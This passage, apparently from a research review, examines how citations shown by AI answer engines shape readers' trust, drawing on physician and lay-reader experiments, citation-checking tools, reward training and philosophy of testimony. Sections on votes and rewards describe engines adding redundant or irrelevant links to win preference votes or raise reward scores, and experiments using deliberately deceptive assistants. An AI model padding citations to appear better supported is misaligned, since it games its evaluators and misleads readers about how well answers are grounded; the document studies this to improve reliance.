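| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians followed CORA much more often when a citation seemed to support its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. They gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support it.

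Physicians had good reason to give weight to apparent support. When only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right 84% of the time if a citation seemed supportive and 67% of the time if none did. But among cases with apparent support, physicians did little to separate good advice from bad, switching in 76.9% of the cases where CORA was right and 65.2% of those where it was wrong. CORA was wrong in only 23 of these cases, so the true gap could be anything from slightly below zero to more than 30 points.

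The resistance figures also rest on few decisions (23 and 25), so they are imprecise. The 95% intervals run from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. These ranges are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but its size is very uncertain.

The cause of the link between support ratings and switching is also uncertain, because the researchers didn't assign support at random. Someone who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read a passage generously, marked it as supportive and then switched. In that case, the rating would predict the switch without having caused it. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, which would have made both the passages and the answers look better.

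CORA showed citations with every answer, so the study can't show how the physicians would have behaved without them. The abstract nevertheless states that "citations created an important asymmetry". The discussion section is worded more carefully and describes the estimates of harm as "imprecise and observational".

Chanda and colleagues suggest that a citation that is on topic but doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no support, because it makes the answer look verified. Their results are compatible with this, but an experiment to test it would have to vary the sources and the correctness of the answers separately.

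### Links on right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For every question, they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Each person saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, in random order.

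The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What accompanied the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When there was no explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, though the researchers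 don't list the rise for right answers among their significant effects.

Most answer engines write more than a bare yes or no, so the two rows with explanations are closer to what people usually see. Adding sources to an explanation raised agreement with right answers by only 1.7 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 5.9 points. The analysis found no clear evidence that sources worked less well alongside an explanation, so the smaller effect may be due to chance. Even with sources, people accepted about seven out of ten wrong answers.

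Participants didn't answer alone first, so those counted as agreeing with Theta may include people who would have given the same answer without it. But Kim and colleagues assigned the sources at random, so their experiment is much better evidence of the effect of adding sources than the CORA study is.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) suggest a reason for the contrast between sources and explanations. Sources, they say, make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Kim and colleagues' data on clicks fit this only in part. People opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had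 sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources.

People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in general. Even those who opened a source accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while working with ChatGPT. Checking sources helped one of them discover that ChatGPT had given the wrong size for a Go board. But in four of the 30 tasks where participants checked sources, they ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

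Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers also contradicted themselves, which gave readers a visible clue to the error. The one about Brazil put the country's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, not two thirds. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that readers can use evidence of an error when the explanation contains it.

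### What the linked pages contained

Kim and colleagues took Theta's sources from Perplexity and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, which is often not true of citations outside the study. A reader who opened one of Theta's sources could therefore often find the right answer there. In their comments, 45 participants said they had departed from Theta's answer when the sources conflicted with it.

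In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) also gave readers mostly accurate evidence. Their 560 US participants each rated nine AI answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were correct, three contained a minor error and three a major one. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question, and the third group ran their own searches.

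| | Correct | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| With three search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| With the reader's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

The search results made people more sceptical of wrong answers without making them doubt correct ones. The gap between correct answers and those with a minor error roughly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.62 points, and grew to 0.74 when people ran their own searches. Participants who saw search results (3.34) or ran searches (3.33) also rated the AI lower overall than those who did neither (3.55). A company that judged the feature by how much users liked the product might therefore conclude that it had failed, even though it helped users find errors.

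These ratings measure trust, not reliance, and readers still rated answers with minor errors above the midpoint of the scale. About 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer, which Nahar and colleagues think is why the results helped. They didn't test what happens when the results are wrong or irrelevant. Unlike citations, the results came from searching for the question, so nobody had selected them to support the AI's answer.

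This difference may reconcile the physicians' behaviour with the two experiments on lay readers. Readers have a reason to reject a wrong answer when the linked page contradicts it, but a reason to accept it when the page repeats the error or comes close enough to look like support. An engine that picks pages because they agree with its answer will more often link to pages of the second kind.

In Łajewska and Balog's study, only the better answer in a pair ever came with sources, so sources were a reliable sign of quality there. In real products, wrong answers also have links. In the CORA study, physicians saw apparent support in 121 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, but also in 23 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong.

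Chanda and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the question. It would present right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, evidence that only matches the topic, evidence that contradicts them, or no citations. Few studies come close to this design. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people respond to AI advice, and only two of them varied the sources. One is Kim and colleagues' experiment. The other dealt with AI-generated misinformation, and its source-focused intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims.

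For law, Blanchard and colleagues cite court cases instead of experiments. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents that cited made-up legal authorities. These cases show that trained professionals sometimes accept false citations, but not how often they catch them.

A chatbot's conversational style can also affect whether people notice its mistakes. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm than when it was neutral. People who knew more about chatbots did better on the questions it got wrong.

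### Confidence and accuracy

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources raised readers' confidence whether Theta's answer was right or wrong. Readers who could sense when an answer was wrong would feel less confident after accepting it, and might look further before acting on it.

| | Confidence (1 to 7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Theta right, no sources | 4.55 | 67.2% |
| Theta right, sources | 5.50 | 73.4% |
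| Theta wrong, no sources | 4.92 | 21.8% |
| Theta wrong, sources | 5.43 | 31.8% |

For answers without explanations, sources raised participants' confidence by 0.95 points when Theta was right and 0.51 points when it was wrong. A larger increase for right answers is desirable, but participants who saw sources still ended up almost equally confident in both cases, even though they were right more than twice as often when Theta was right. When Theta was wrong and gave both sources and an explanation, average confidence was higher still, at 5.61, and only 23.1% of participants' answers were correct.

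People's confidence was just as poor a guide to whether they were right in a health experiment. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, had people use a search engine to answer one of three questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. Some saw only an ordinary list of results. Others also saw an overview from an AI that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. Of those who saw only the list, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who also saw the overview. The two groups' average confidence was nearly identical, at 5.33 and 5.27 out of 7.

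Bink and colleagues didn't vary citations, so their experiment doesn't show whether links would have helped. Everyone could open the search results, but only 64.2% of people with the overview opened at least one, compared with 85.2% of those without it. Across the whole study, which also included a group with a chatbot that coached them in evaluating sources, people who opened a result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who didn't. Part of that gap exists because the group without an overview was more likely to open a result and also had no wrong answer to mislead them.

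The way people chose search results may have limited how much they learned from them. Snippets that gave only a "yes" were about twice as common as those that gave only a "no", even though the correct answer to two of the three questions was "no". Readers looking for confirmation that a treatment works can therefore find it easily, whether or not it does. When people's first click went to one of these two kinds of snippet, it went to a "yes" 96.9% of the time, far more often than the two-to-one ratio would explain.

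Studies of other tasks also find that people's confidence doesn't match their accuracy. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers secretly replaced a helpful AI assistant with a deceptive one. Accuracy fell to around 20% among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but their confidence didn't drop. MIT News describes a study of AI and news in which about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at detection while they were getting worse.

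Neither study tested citations, but together with the other experiments, they suggest that readers can't rely on their own doubt to know when to check an answer. Nahar and colleagues found a partial exception. Their participants were least confident in their judgments about answers with minor errors, which were also the hardest to judge. Search results alone didn't significantly change that confidence.

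### Better averages and harder errors

Sources could improve readers' decisions on average and still make readers more likely to accept the wrong answers that remain. The physicians' results show how this could happen. Suppose that apparent support caused the differences in the physicians' behaviour. We can then apply the rates with and without apparent support to all 219 cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both.

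| Physicians' behaviour | Errors corrected (of 171) | Correct answers lost (of 48) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if no citation ever seemed supportive | 58 | 4 | 54 |
| As observed | 110 | 17 | 93 |
| As if a citation always seemed supportive | 131 | 31 | 100 |
| Copying CORA every time | 171 | 48 | 123 |

If every answer had looked well supported, the physicians would have ended up with seven more correct answers overall, even though CORA's answers would have been no better. But they would have lost almost twice that many correct answers that they already had. When a system is usually right, even misleading signs of support can raise average accuracy by making people defer to it more often.

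That benefit depends on the system's accuracy. Under the same assumption, making every answer appear supported, rather than none, helps only if the AI is right in more than about 57% of the cases where exactly one of the two is right. CORA was right in 78% of them, but it had an advantage over a typical answer engine because the study used only questions for which CORA had judged its own search results sufficient.

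In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with wrong answers less often when sources were added, which is evidence that sources don't always make errors harder to resist. How often people resist wrong answers probably depends on how often those answers come with convincing support. The physicians resisted 64.6% of the wrong answers in question, nearly half of which had a citation that seemed to support them. If their rates of resistance to answers with and without apparent support stayed the same, they would resist about 81% when one wrong answer in five had such a citation, and about 46% when four in five did.

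Whether the losses outweigh the gains also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Chanda and colleagues call giving up a correct answer for an incorrect one the more dangerous kind of error, but a wrong diagnosis harms a patient equally whether or not the physician had it right at first. On that view, 110 corrections outweigh 23 losses unless the losses involve more serious conditions, and the published counts don't show whether they do.

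A better reason to worry about errors that look well supported is that many physicians may make the same one. Physicians working alone tend to make different mistakes, so one may catch an error that another missed. If they all consult the same system, they may see the same wrong answer with the same convincing passage, and a patient who asks for a second opinion could be given that answer again.

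## Which ways of showing sources bring trust closer to accuracy?

A reader who is given only a link has to open the page, find the relevant paragraph and compare it with the answer. Other designs do part of this work in advance. Readers may then be more willing to check, but they also depend on the person or program that did the work.

| Design | What it asks of the reader | Tested on readers? |
|---|---|---|
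| Link to a full document | Find the relevant part and judge it | Yes |
| Quoted passages | Judge a few sentences or paragraphs | Yes |
| AI explanation | Judge an argument for the answer | Yes |
| Marks on unsupported statements | Check, correct or ignore them | Yes, in small studies |
| Notes on disagreement among sources | Decide which source to believe | In one related experiment |
| Number of independent sources | Give copies less weight | Apparently only on AI models |
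| Warnings and pauses | Slow down or look further | Yes, but mostly without sources |

### Full documents, passages and explanations

The most direct comparison is by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (March 2026), who asked 162 US adults to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group of 54 saw the full article, a second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

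| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, so readers did about as well with the paragraphs as with the full article, and took less time. They were faster still with the explanations, but accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that readers caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the explanations. Most of this gap doesn't show up in overall accuracy because most of the answers were right.

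The paragraphs also made people less likely to accept correct answers. By the same calculation, people who had them accepted only about 84% of the correct answers, compared with 91% for the full article and 98% for the explanations. Three paragraphs may not contain enough to confirm an answer that draws on a whole article, and some readers probably rejected such answers to be safe. In an exploratory analysis of lists and summaries, people made significantly more accurate judgments with the full article than with the explanations. They were also more accurate with the full article than with the paragraphs, but that difference was not significant.

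The explanations had a built-in bias. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An explanation from a model instructed to look for mistakes might do less harm. The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the material, so the results describe people who looked at the evidence and don't show how many would look unprompted.

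### Bringing the evidence closer

More people may look at evidence when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on each of eight claims or do more research. Two documents were available in the same window, one click away. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim they assessed, and only three people opened none. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened an outside link in only 26% of the cases where links were available. Convenience may not explain the whole gap, because the first experiment also gave people up to five minutes per claim and made assessing the AI their main task.

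*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with eight AI users, a survey of 1,000 more and an experiment with 5,151. The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, tended to prefer short excerpts to bare links, and wanted the excerpts attached to specific claims. One liked being able to see "exactly which part was taken from the source". They disagreed about how many sources an answer needs. One suggested "at least 10 good sources", while others thought a single credible source was enough.

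The experiment tested two simpler indicators, source icons and confidence ratings. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer came with one indicator, both or neither. Half of the versions were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

Participants rated correct answers as only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, at 3.78 versus 3.63 on a five-point scale. The indicators had small effects, and ratings with them often didn't differ from ratings without them. Among answers with a confidence indicator, high confidence raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points compared with low confidence, about as much as being correct did. There was no sign that this effect was weaker for wrong answers. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the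 type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust.

Warren and colleagues conclude that sources are "necessary, but not sufficient alone". They base "necessary" on what people said they valued, because the experiment didn't show that source icons helped them recognize errors. The evidence that sources are not sufficient is stronger, but participants saw screenshots, so they couldn't open the sources. The experiment therefore tested how readers respond to the appearance of sources, which is often all they see in practice.

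A short excerpt can still leave out a qualification, such as a note at the bottom of the council's timetable that excludes public holidays. A link beside the excerpt would let Ana check the full page.

### Marking statements that lack support

PaperTrail is an interface for researchers who use AI to answer questions about scientific papers. It splits both the answer and the papers into separate claims and matches them. It then marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and shows claims from the papers that are missing from the answer. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations.

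The researchers trusted the AI significantly less when they used PaperTrail, but they didn't edit its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and the effort of editing, and participants' comments suggest that the extra information cluttered the screen. The measure of reliance was also crude because it counted the characters people changed. Correcting one false number would barely affect it, even if that number was the only serious error.

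Marks may influence readers more when a better answer is available. Łajewska and Balog had participants compare two answers. Adding source links to individual statements in the better answer, and a notice to the worse one that it had no traceable source, moved 27 of 100 choices to the better answer. Listing the supporting passages without linking them to statements moved 23 of 100. Those figures are too close to rank the two designs, particularly since each was tested on different questions. These participants could respond to a warning by picking the other answer, whereas PaperTrail's users had to correct the text themselves.

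### Disagreement and common origins

*Show me the evidence* comes closest to testing the effect of pointing out disagreement among sources. One group read explanations of how agreement or conflict between the two source documents affected the AI's certainty, a second read ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third read no explanations. All three groups followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, but the type of explanation did not significantly change how often they relied on the AI.

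This is weak evidence against the idea, because most participants read both documents and could find the conflicts themselves. The explanations were also hard to follow. One, about whether wind turbines generate as much energy as it takes to build them, listed the match between "expended to" and "invested in building" as a reason for lower certainty. A plainer note, such as "The council lists the pool as closed, but a forum post gives an opening time of 9 a.m.", might be more useful. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a more detailed design, in which a citation expands into excerpts with labels for how far each one supports the claim.

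A label could also tell readers how many of the cited sources are independent. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer had passed an automatic test of correctness, but 33.2% cited several sources that traced back to too few independent origins. Without such a label, readers would probably think those answers had more independent support than they did.

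Nobody seems to have tested such a label on readers, but *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested something similar on language models that judged whether to accept a claim. The table shows how often two of the models accepted the claim.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 64% |
| Three copies from different outlets | 71% | 76% |
| Three copies and a note that they share one source | 74% | 0% |

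The note had almost no effect on Llama 3.2. Gemini Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, even the true ones, although it had accepted most claims from a single report when there was no note. A sensible reader would treat three copies like one report, and neither model did. People may respond better, but a test of the label should check both whether they ignore it and whether it makes them reject true claims.

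### Warnings and pauses

Warnings can make readers more cautious about correct and incorrect answers alike. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. The advice either was unchanged, included a disclaimer, had uncertain words highlighted, or gave guidance without a direct answer.

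The changes reduced overreliance but generally also made people less likely to use good advice. Only the disclaimer improved the overall balance, and only on the logic questions. Guidance without an answer helped people keep their own correct answers but took significantly longer to work through. The experiment had no sources, and Bo and colleagues chose tasks that a web search couldn't solve, so a reader who took the disclaimer seriously had little to check the advice against. A warning next to a relevant passage might work better, but this experiment didn't test that.

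Another approach is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), interventions of this kind, which interrupt automatic acceptance, have reduced overreliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This approach also suits a doctor making a diagnosis better than a person using a search engine. Ana has no useful opinion about the pool's opening hours to record first, and a compulsory pause would probably only annoy her.

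### Checking citations before the reader sees them

An engine can also test its citations before it displays them, which takes no effort from the reader. The simplest test is whether each address exists. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a short program that requests each web address and looks up missing pages in the Wayback Machine. They gave it to three AI models answering 435 expert-written questions, so that the models could replace links that failed.

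| Model | Failed links before | Failed links after | Links the tool couldn't classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

These are large improvements, but the last column makes them less certain because the tool can't classify some pages, such as those that block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such addresses in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, another 1% to 2% of the models' links don't work. GPT-5.1's failure rate is also 2.4% in the paper's breakdown of every address the models proposed, so 0.6% may be slightly too low.

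The tool helps only if the model acts on the results. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed.

Dead links are also a smaller problem than working links to pages that don't support the statement. Rao and colleagues didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the statements they were cited for, and a model could pass the tool's check by replacing a dead link with any working page.

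A stricter system checks whether sources support each claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes such a process for clinical answers that quote their sources. A program first catches invented quotations by checking whether each one appears word for word in the cited source. A language model then judges whether the quotations fully support the claim on their own, which is meant to catch real quotations that don't establish the point.

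Linking claims to exact passages doesn't guarantee that the passages are relevant. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that two methods of doing this got better at identifying the evidence but selected citations that were less close in meaning to the claims.

When a claim fails a check, the system has to remove it, rewrite it or find a better source. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that carries out research and writes it up. Its writing model must label the evidence for each claim, and a verifier automatically removes any claim labelled "unsourced". For claims about other papers, a language model checks whether the cited paper's abstract supports the claim. This is quick, but a claim could fail if its support appears only in the body of the paper.

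Deleting an unsupported statement always makes an answer look better supported, because the share of supported statements rises even though the engine has found no new evidence. Deleting the statement that the pool's café is open helps Ana if the café is closed, but otherwise she loses a correct and useful fact. Rewriting it as "I couldn't find the café's hours" would at least tell her what to ask when she phones.

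### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A language model that checks another model's work may misread a page the same way the first model did. Suppose an answer engine writes 100 statements, 20 of them unsupported, and a checker normally catches 80% of such errors. If the two make unrelated mistakes, four unsupported statements remain. But if the checker repeats the engine's misreading in 10 of the 20 cases, it misses those 10 and catches eight of the other 10, so 12 remain. Readers who know that the engine checks its citations may trust those 12 more than they otherwise would.

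A model can remove many errors even by checking its own work. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) studied how AI systems judge whether earlier papers had already addressed a research question. In one test, the systems labelled a paper they had been given as a close match to the question 38 times, and independent checks rejected 26 of those matches. The systems' own checks removed 21 of the 26 wrong matches but also 3 of the 12 correct ones, so the share of wrong matches fell from 68% to 36%.

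Other results are much worse. Xu, Qiu and colleagues, who surveyed researchers' citation habits, also asked 13 models with web search to decide whether each of 100 references was valid. Half were valid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, but the models averaged 38%. Only ERNIE scored above 50%. It reached 56% by rejecting almost every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

It makes sense to use an ordinary program for tests with a definite answer, such as whether a link works or a quotation is exact. Judging whether a source supports a claim still requires a person or an AI model to read both. A model from a different developer than the one that wrote the answer may share fewer of its mistakes, but similar training data could still lead both to the same error.

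### What votes and rewards encourage

Developers can use users' votes to choose or train their systems. In Search Arena, answers with more citations were more likely to win votes, and irrelevant citations predicted wins almost as well as supporting ones. If extra links themselves attract votes, developers who rely on those votes have a reason to add links whether or not they support the answer.

Even a slight preference for more links could have a large effect. Suppose two versions of an engine write the same answers, but one adds five redundant links and each voter has a 55% chance of choosing it. Over 1,000 votes, that version would win about 99.9% of the time. A developer who kept the winner would end up with longer lists of links but no more accurate answers.

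Search Arena's correlational data don't show that this has happened, and long lists of sources in current products could have other causes. A better test would measure how many links the same model gives, and how often they support the text, before and after training on votes. If the model gave more links but they supported the text no more often, the votes would be a likely cause. Replacing the voters with a language model wouldn't necessarily help, since three copies of one report were enough to persuade Llama 3.2.

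Rewarding only correct answers has a different problem, which is that a correct answer gets the same reward however well or badly it uses its sources. Zhao and colleagues give the example of four answers that all correctly state the year 1945. The first cites two independent sources, the second cites three copies of one source, the third ignores a source that disagrees, and the fourth cites a disagreeing source as support.

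Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to score how well an answer uses its sources, and used its scores as the reward for training another model, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B had to answer from a fixed set of pages, and the reward did not depend on whether its answers were correct. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after training. It put each answer through a series of tests and stopped at the first one the answer failed.

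| First problem found | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation for a main claim | 186 | 20 |
| Fewer than two supporting sources | 42 | 4 |
| Sources not independent | 123 | 172 |
| Disagreement among sources overlooked | 63 | 110 |
| Evidence combined or weighed badly | 73 | 156 |
| None | 25 | 50 |

The average score on the judge's 1-to-7 scale rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of the gain came from answers that had previously lacked a valid citation. More answers had sources that weren't independent, because far more answers reached that test. Among those that reached it, the share that failed fell from 43% to 35%. Some of these failures were unavoidable, since for some questions all the supporting pages had the same origin.

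This reward also has a weakness similar to the problem with votes. It favours answers with at least two supporting sources, so an engine can raise its score by adding links. Requiring independent sources is meant to prevent padding, but if the scoring model mistakes a reprinted article for a second source, training will reward the engine for citing both.

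## Is it reasonable to believe a cited answer without checking it?

Readers will keep believing most answers without opening a source, however well the search engine displays its sources. Philosophers have long discussed a similar case, which they call testimony: learning something from what another person tells us. Some think a hearer needs positive reasons to trust the speaker, while others treat belief as the proper default. One can also treat a source like a thermometer and ask only how often it has been right.

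### Reasons to trust this speaker

In *Against Gullibility*, the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (1994) argues that nobody has a general right to assume, without evidence, that a speaker is trustworthy. She calls such a right an "epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She reasons that if a significant share of the things of some kind lack a property, we shouldn't conclude that one of them has it merely because it belongs to that kind. False statements are fairly common, so we shouldn't conclude that a statement is true merely because someone made it.

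On her account, a speaker is trustworthy about a statement if the statement is sincere and the speaker is competent, meaning that if the speaker sincerely made the statement, it would be true. Hearers don't have to investigate everyone they meet, but they must be alert enough to notice any signs of dishonesty or confusion, which they mostly do without thinking. If they notice none, they may assume that the speaker is sincere. They may also assume competence, but only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, they need to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. If a stranger on the bus tells Ana when the pool opens on Easter Monday, she needs some reason to think that the stranger would know.

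One might object that nobody meets this standard, since we all learned to talk, and learned much else, by believing adults we could not assess. Fricker accepts this, and agrees that no one could justify everything they have learned from others without relying on what others told them. She asks only for evidence about this speaker on this occasion, which a hearer can collect using everything else she knows. An objection from psychology is harder for her to answer. Research on lie detection suggests that people who watch a speaker for signs of deceit end up with beliefs no more reliable than those of people who trust blindly, and Fricker herself thinks that honest mistakes are harder to spot than lies.

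An answer engine gives Ana even less to watch, because it has no face or tone of voice and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Sincerity may not apply, because a sincere speaker believes what she states, and philosophers dispute whether a language model believes anything. Competence does apply, but an engine has no firsthand knowledge, such as a person has of her own breakfast, because everything it writes comes from web pages or training data. So by Fricker's standard, Ana needs to know how well this engine handles holiday opening hours. She can't learn that from a link, because engines attach links to wrong answers too.

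### Belief as the default

Tyler Burge defended the opposite view in 1993. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out the argument in detail. Burge's "Acceptance Principle" gives people a right to believe whatever they understand someone to be presenting as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. The reasoning goes like this:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because making one takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons.
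2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings hold mostly true beliefs and normally pass them on.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

The second step looks weak, since a rational person can have excellent reasons to lie. Burge replies that reason's function is to present the truth whatever the speaker's personal interests, so a liar is not fully rational in that respect. A hearer may presume that a speaker isn't lying until something suggests otherwise.

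Graham grants the principle but doubts this defence of it, because things often fail at what they are for. A rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger, yet most of its alarms may be false, and rabbits survive anyway. So even if reason has the function of presenting truth, rational beings may not do so reliably. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) raises a different objection that bears directly on citations, arguing that Burge can't properly separate legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones.

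The argument's first step was much safer when only people wrote sentences. Answer engines give intelligible answers, so the principle seems to cover them, but a language model can produce a clear statement about the pool whether or not anything behind it holds the belief and has reasons for it. Graham notes that the argument would work equally well for a Martian or "an intelligent blob", so anyone who thinks that these models reason in Burge's sense could keep the step. They would still have to show that the models' reasoning leads mostly to truth.

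Burge's view also depends on reliability in normal conditions. Graham takes the normal conditions for understanding language to be those in which the human capacity evolved and those in which each person learned to talk. Neither included text written by machines, at least for today's adults. A hearer who leaves normal conditions without noticing keeps her right to believe, but the label "AI Overview" gives Ana a reason to notice. A child who learns to talk partly from chatbots may have different normal conditions.

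In 1998 Burge extended his view to some computers, arguing that mathematicians may accept the output of the program used to prove the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ) much as they accept their own memory of a proof. That program worked through 1,834 cases by a method its programmers understood and could have followed by hand, given enough time. Nobody can follow a language model's steps to an answer like "The pool opens at 9 a.m." in the same way. A simple program that checks whether a quotation appears word for word on the cited page is closer to Burge's example, but it can confirm only that the quotation is there.

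### Reading the engine like an instrument

Ana relies on her thermometer because it has been right before, without wondering whether it is sincere. Fricker describes someone who takes this "barometer" approach to a group of creatures, ignoring what their sounds mean and looking only for correlations between the sounds and the state of the world. Fricker doesn't count the result as knowledge from testimony, because testimony requires a person who came to hold a belief and then expressed it. On that definition, believing an answer engine may not be a case of testimony. The belief can still be reasonable, but only if the engine's record justifies it.

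Relying on a track record suits an answer engine better than the other two approaches, since an engine can have a good record without first-hand knowledge or honesty. But an accurate record is hard to get. Suppose the engine gives Ana 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and she finds out about only three. She will think it is right 97% of the time rather than 90%. Her record also may not apply to later answers, because companies keep replacing their models, whereas a thermometer works the same way from one month to the next.

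Fricker also argues that a theory of why a speaker gets things right predicts their accuracy better than their track record alone, and that we should rely on the theory when the two conflict. If Ana knows that the engine summarizes whatever timetable it finds and may not check the date, she should expect errors on public holidays, no matter how often it has been right on ordinary Tuesdays.

A citation lets her combine these approaches. She can treat the council as the speaker and the engine as a tool for finding and summarizing what the council wrote. She has ordinary reasons to believe the council, since it runs the pool and gains nothing by misleading swimmers. If the engine has a good record of choosing the right page and reporting it accurately for this kind of question, she can reasonably believe the answer without opening the link, but no more firmly than that record warrants.

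### Why a link can make checking feel unnecessary

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in, Baier remarks, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were relying only on his habits. Trust is reliance on someone's goodwill, and it leaves us open to harm that we don't expect that person to do.

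Trusting someone also means letting them use their own judgment, within limits. We expect a babysitter to decide some things about how to look after the child, but if she paints the nursery purple, she goes beyond what we trusted her to do, even if she means well. Baier argues in *Trust* that we give people this discretion because we believe in their goodwill and competence.

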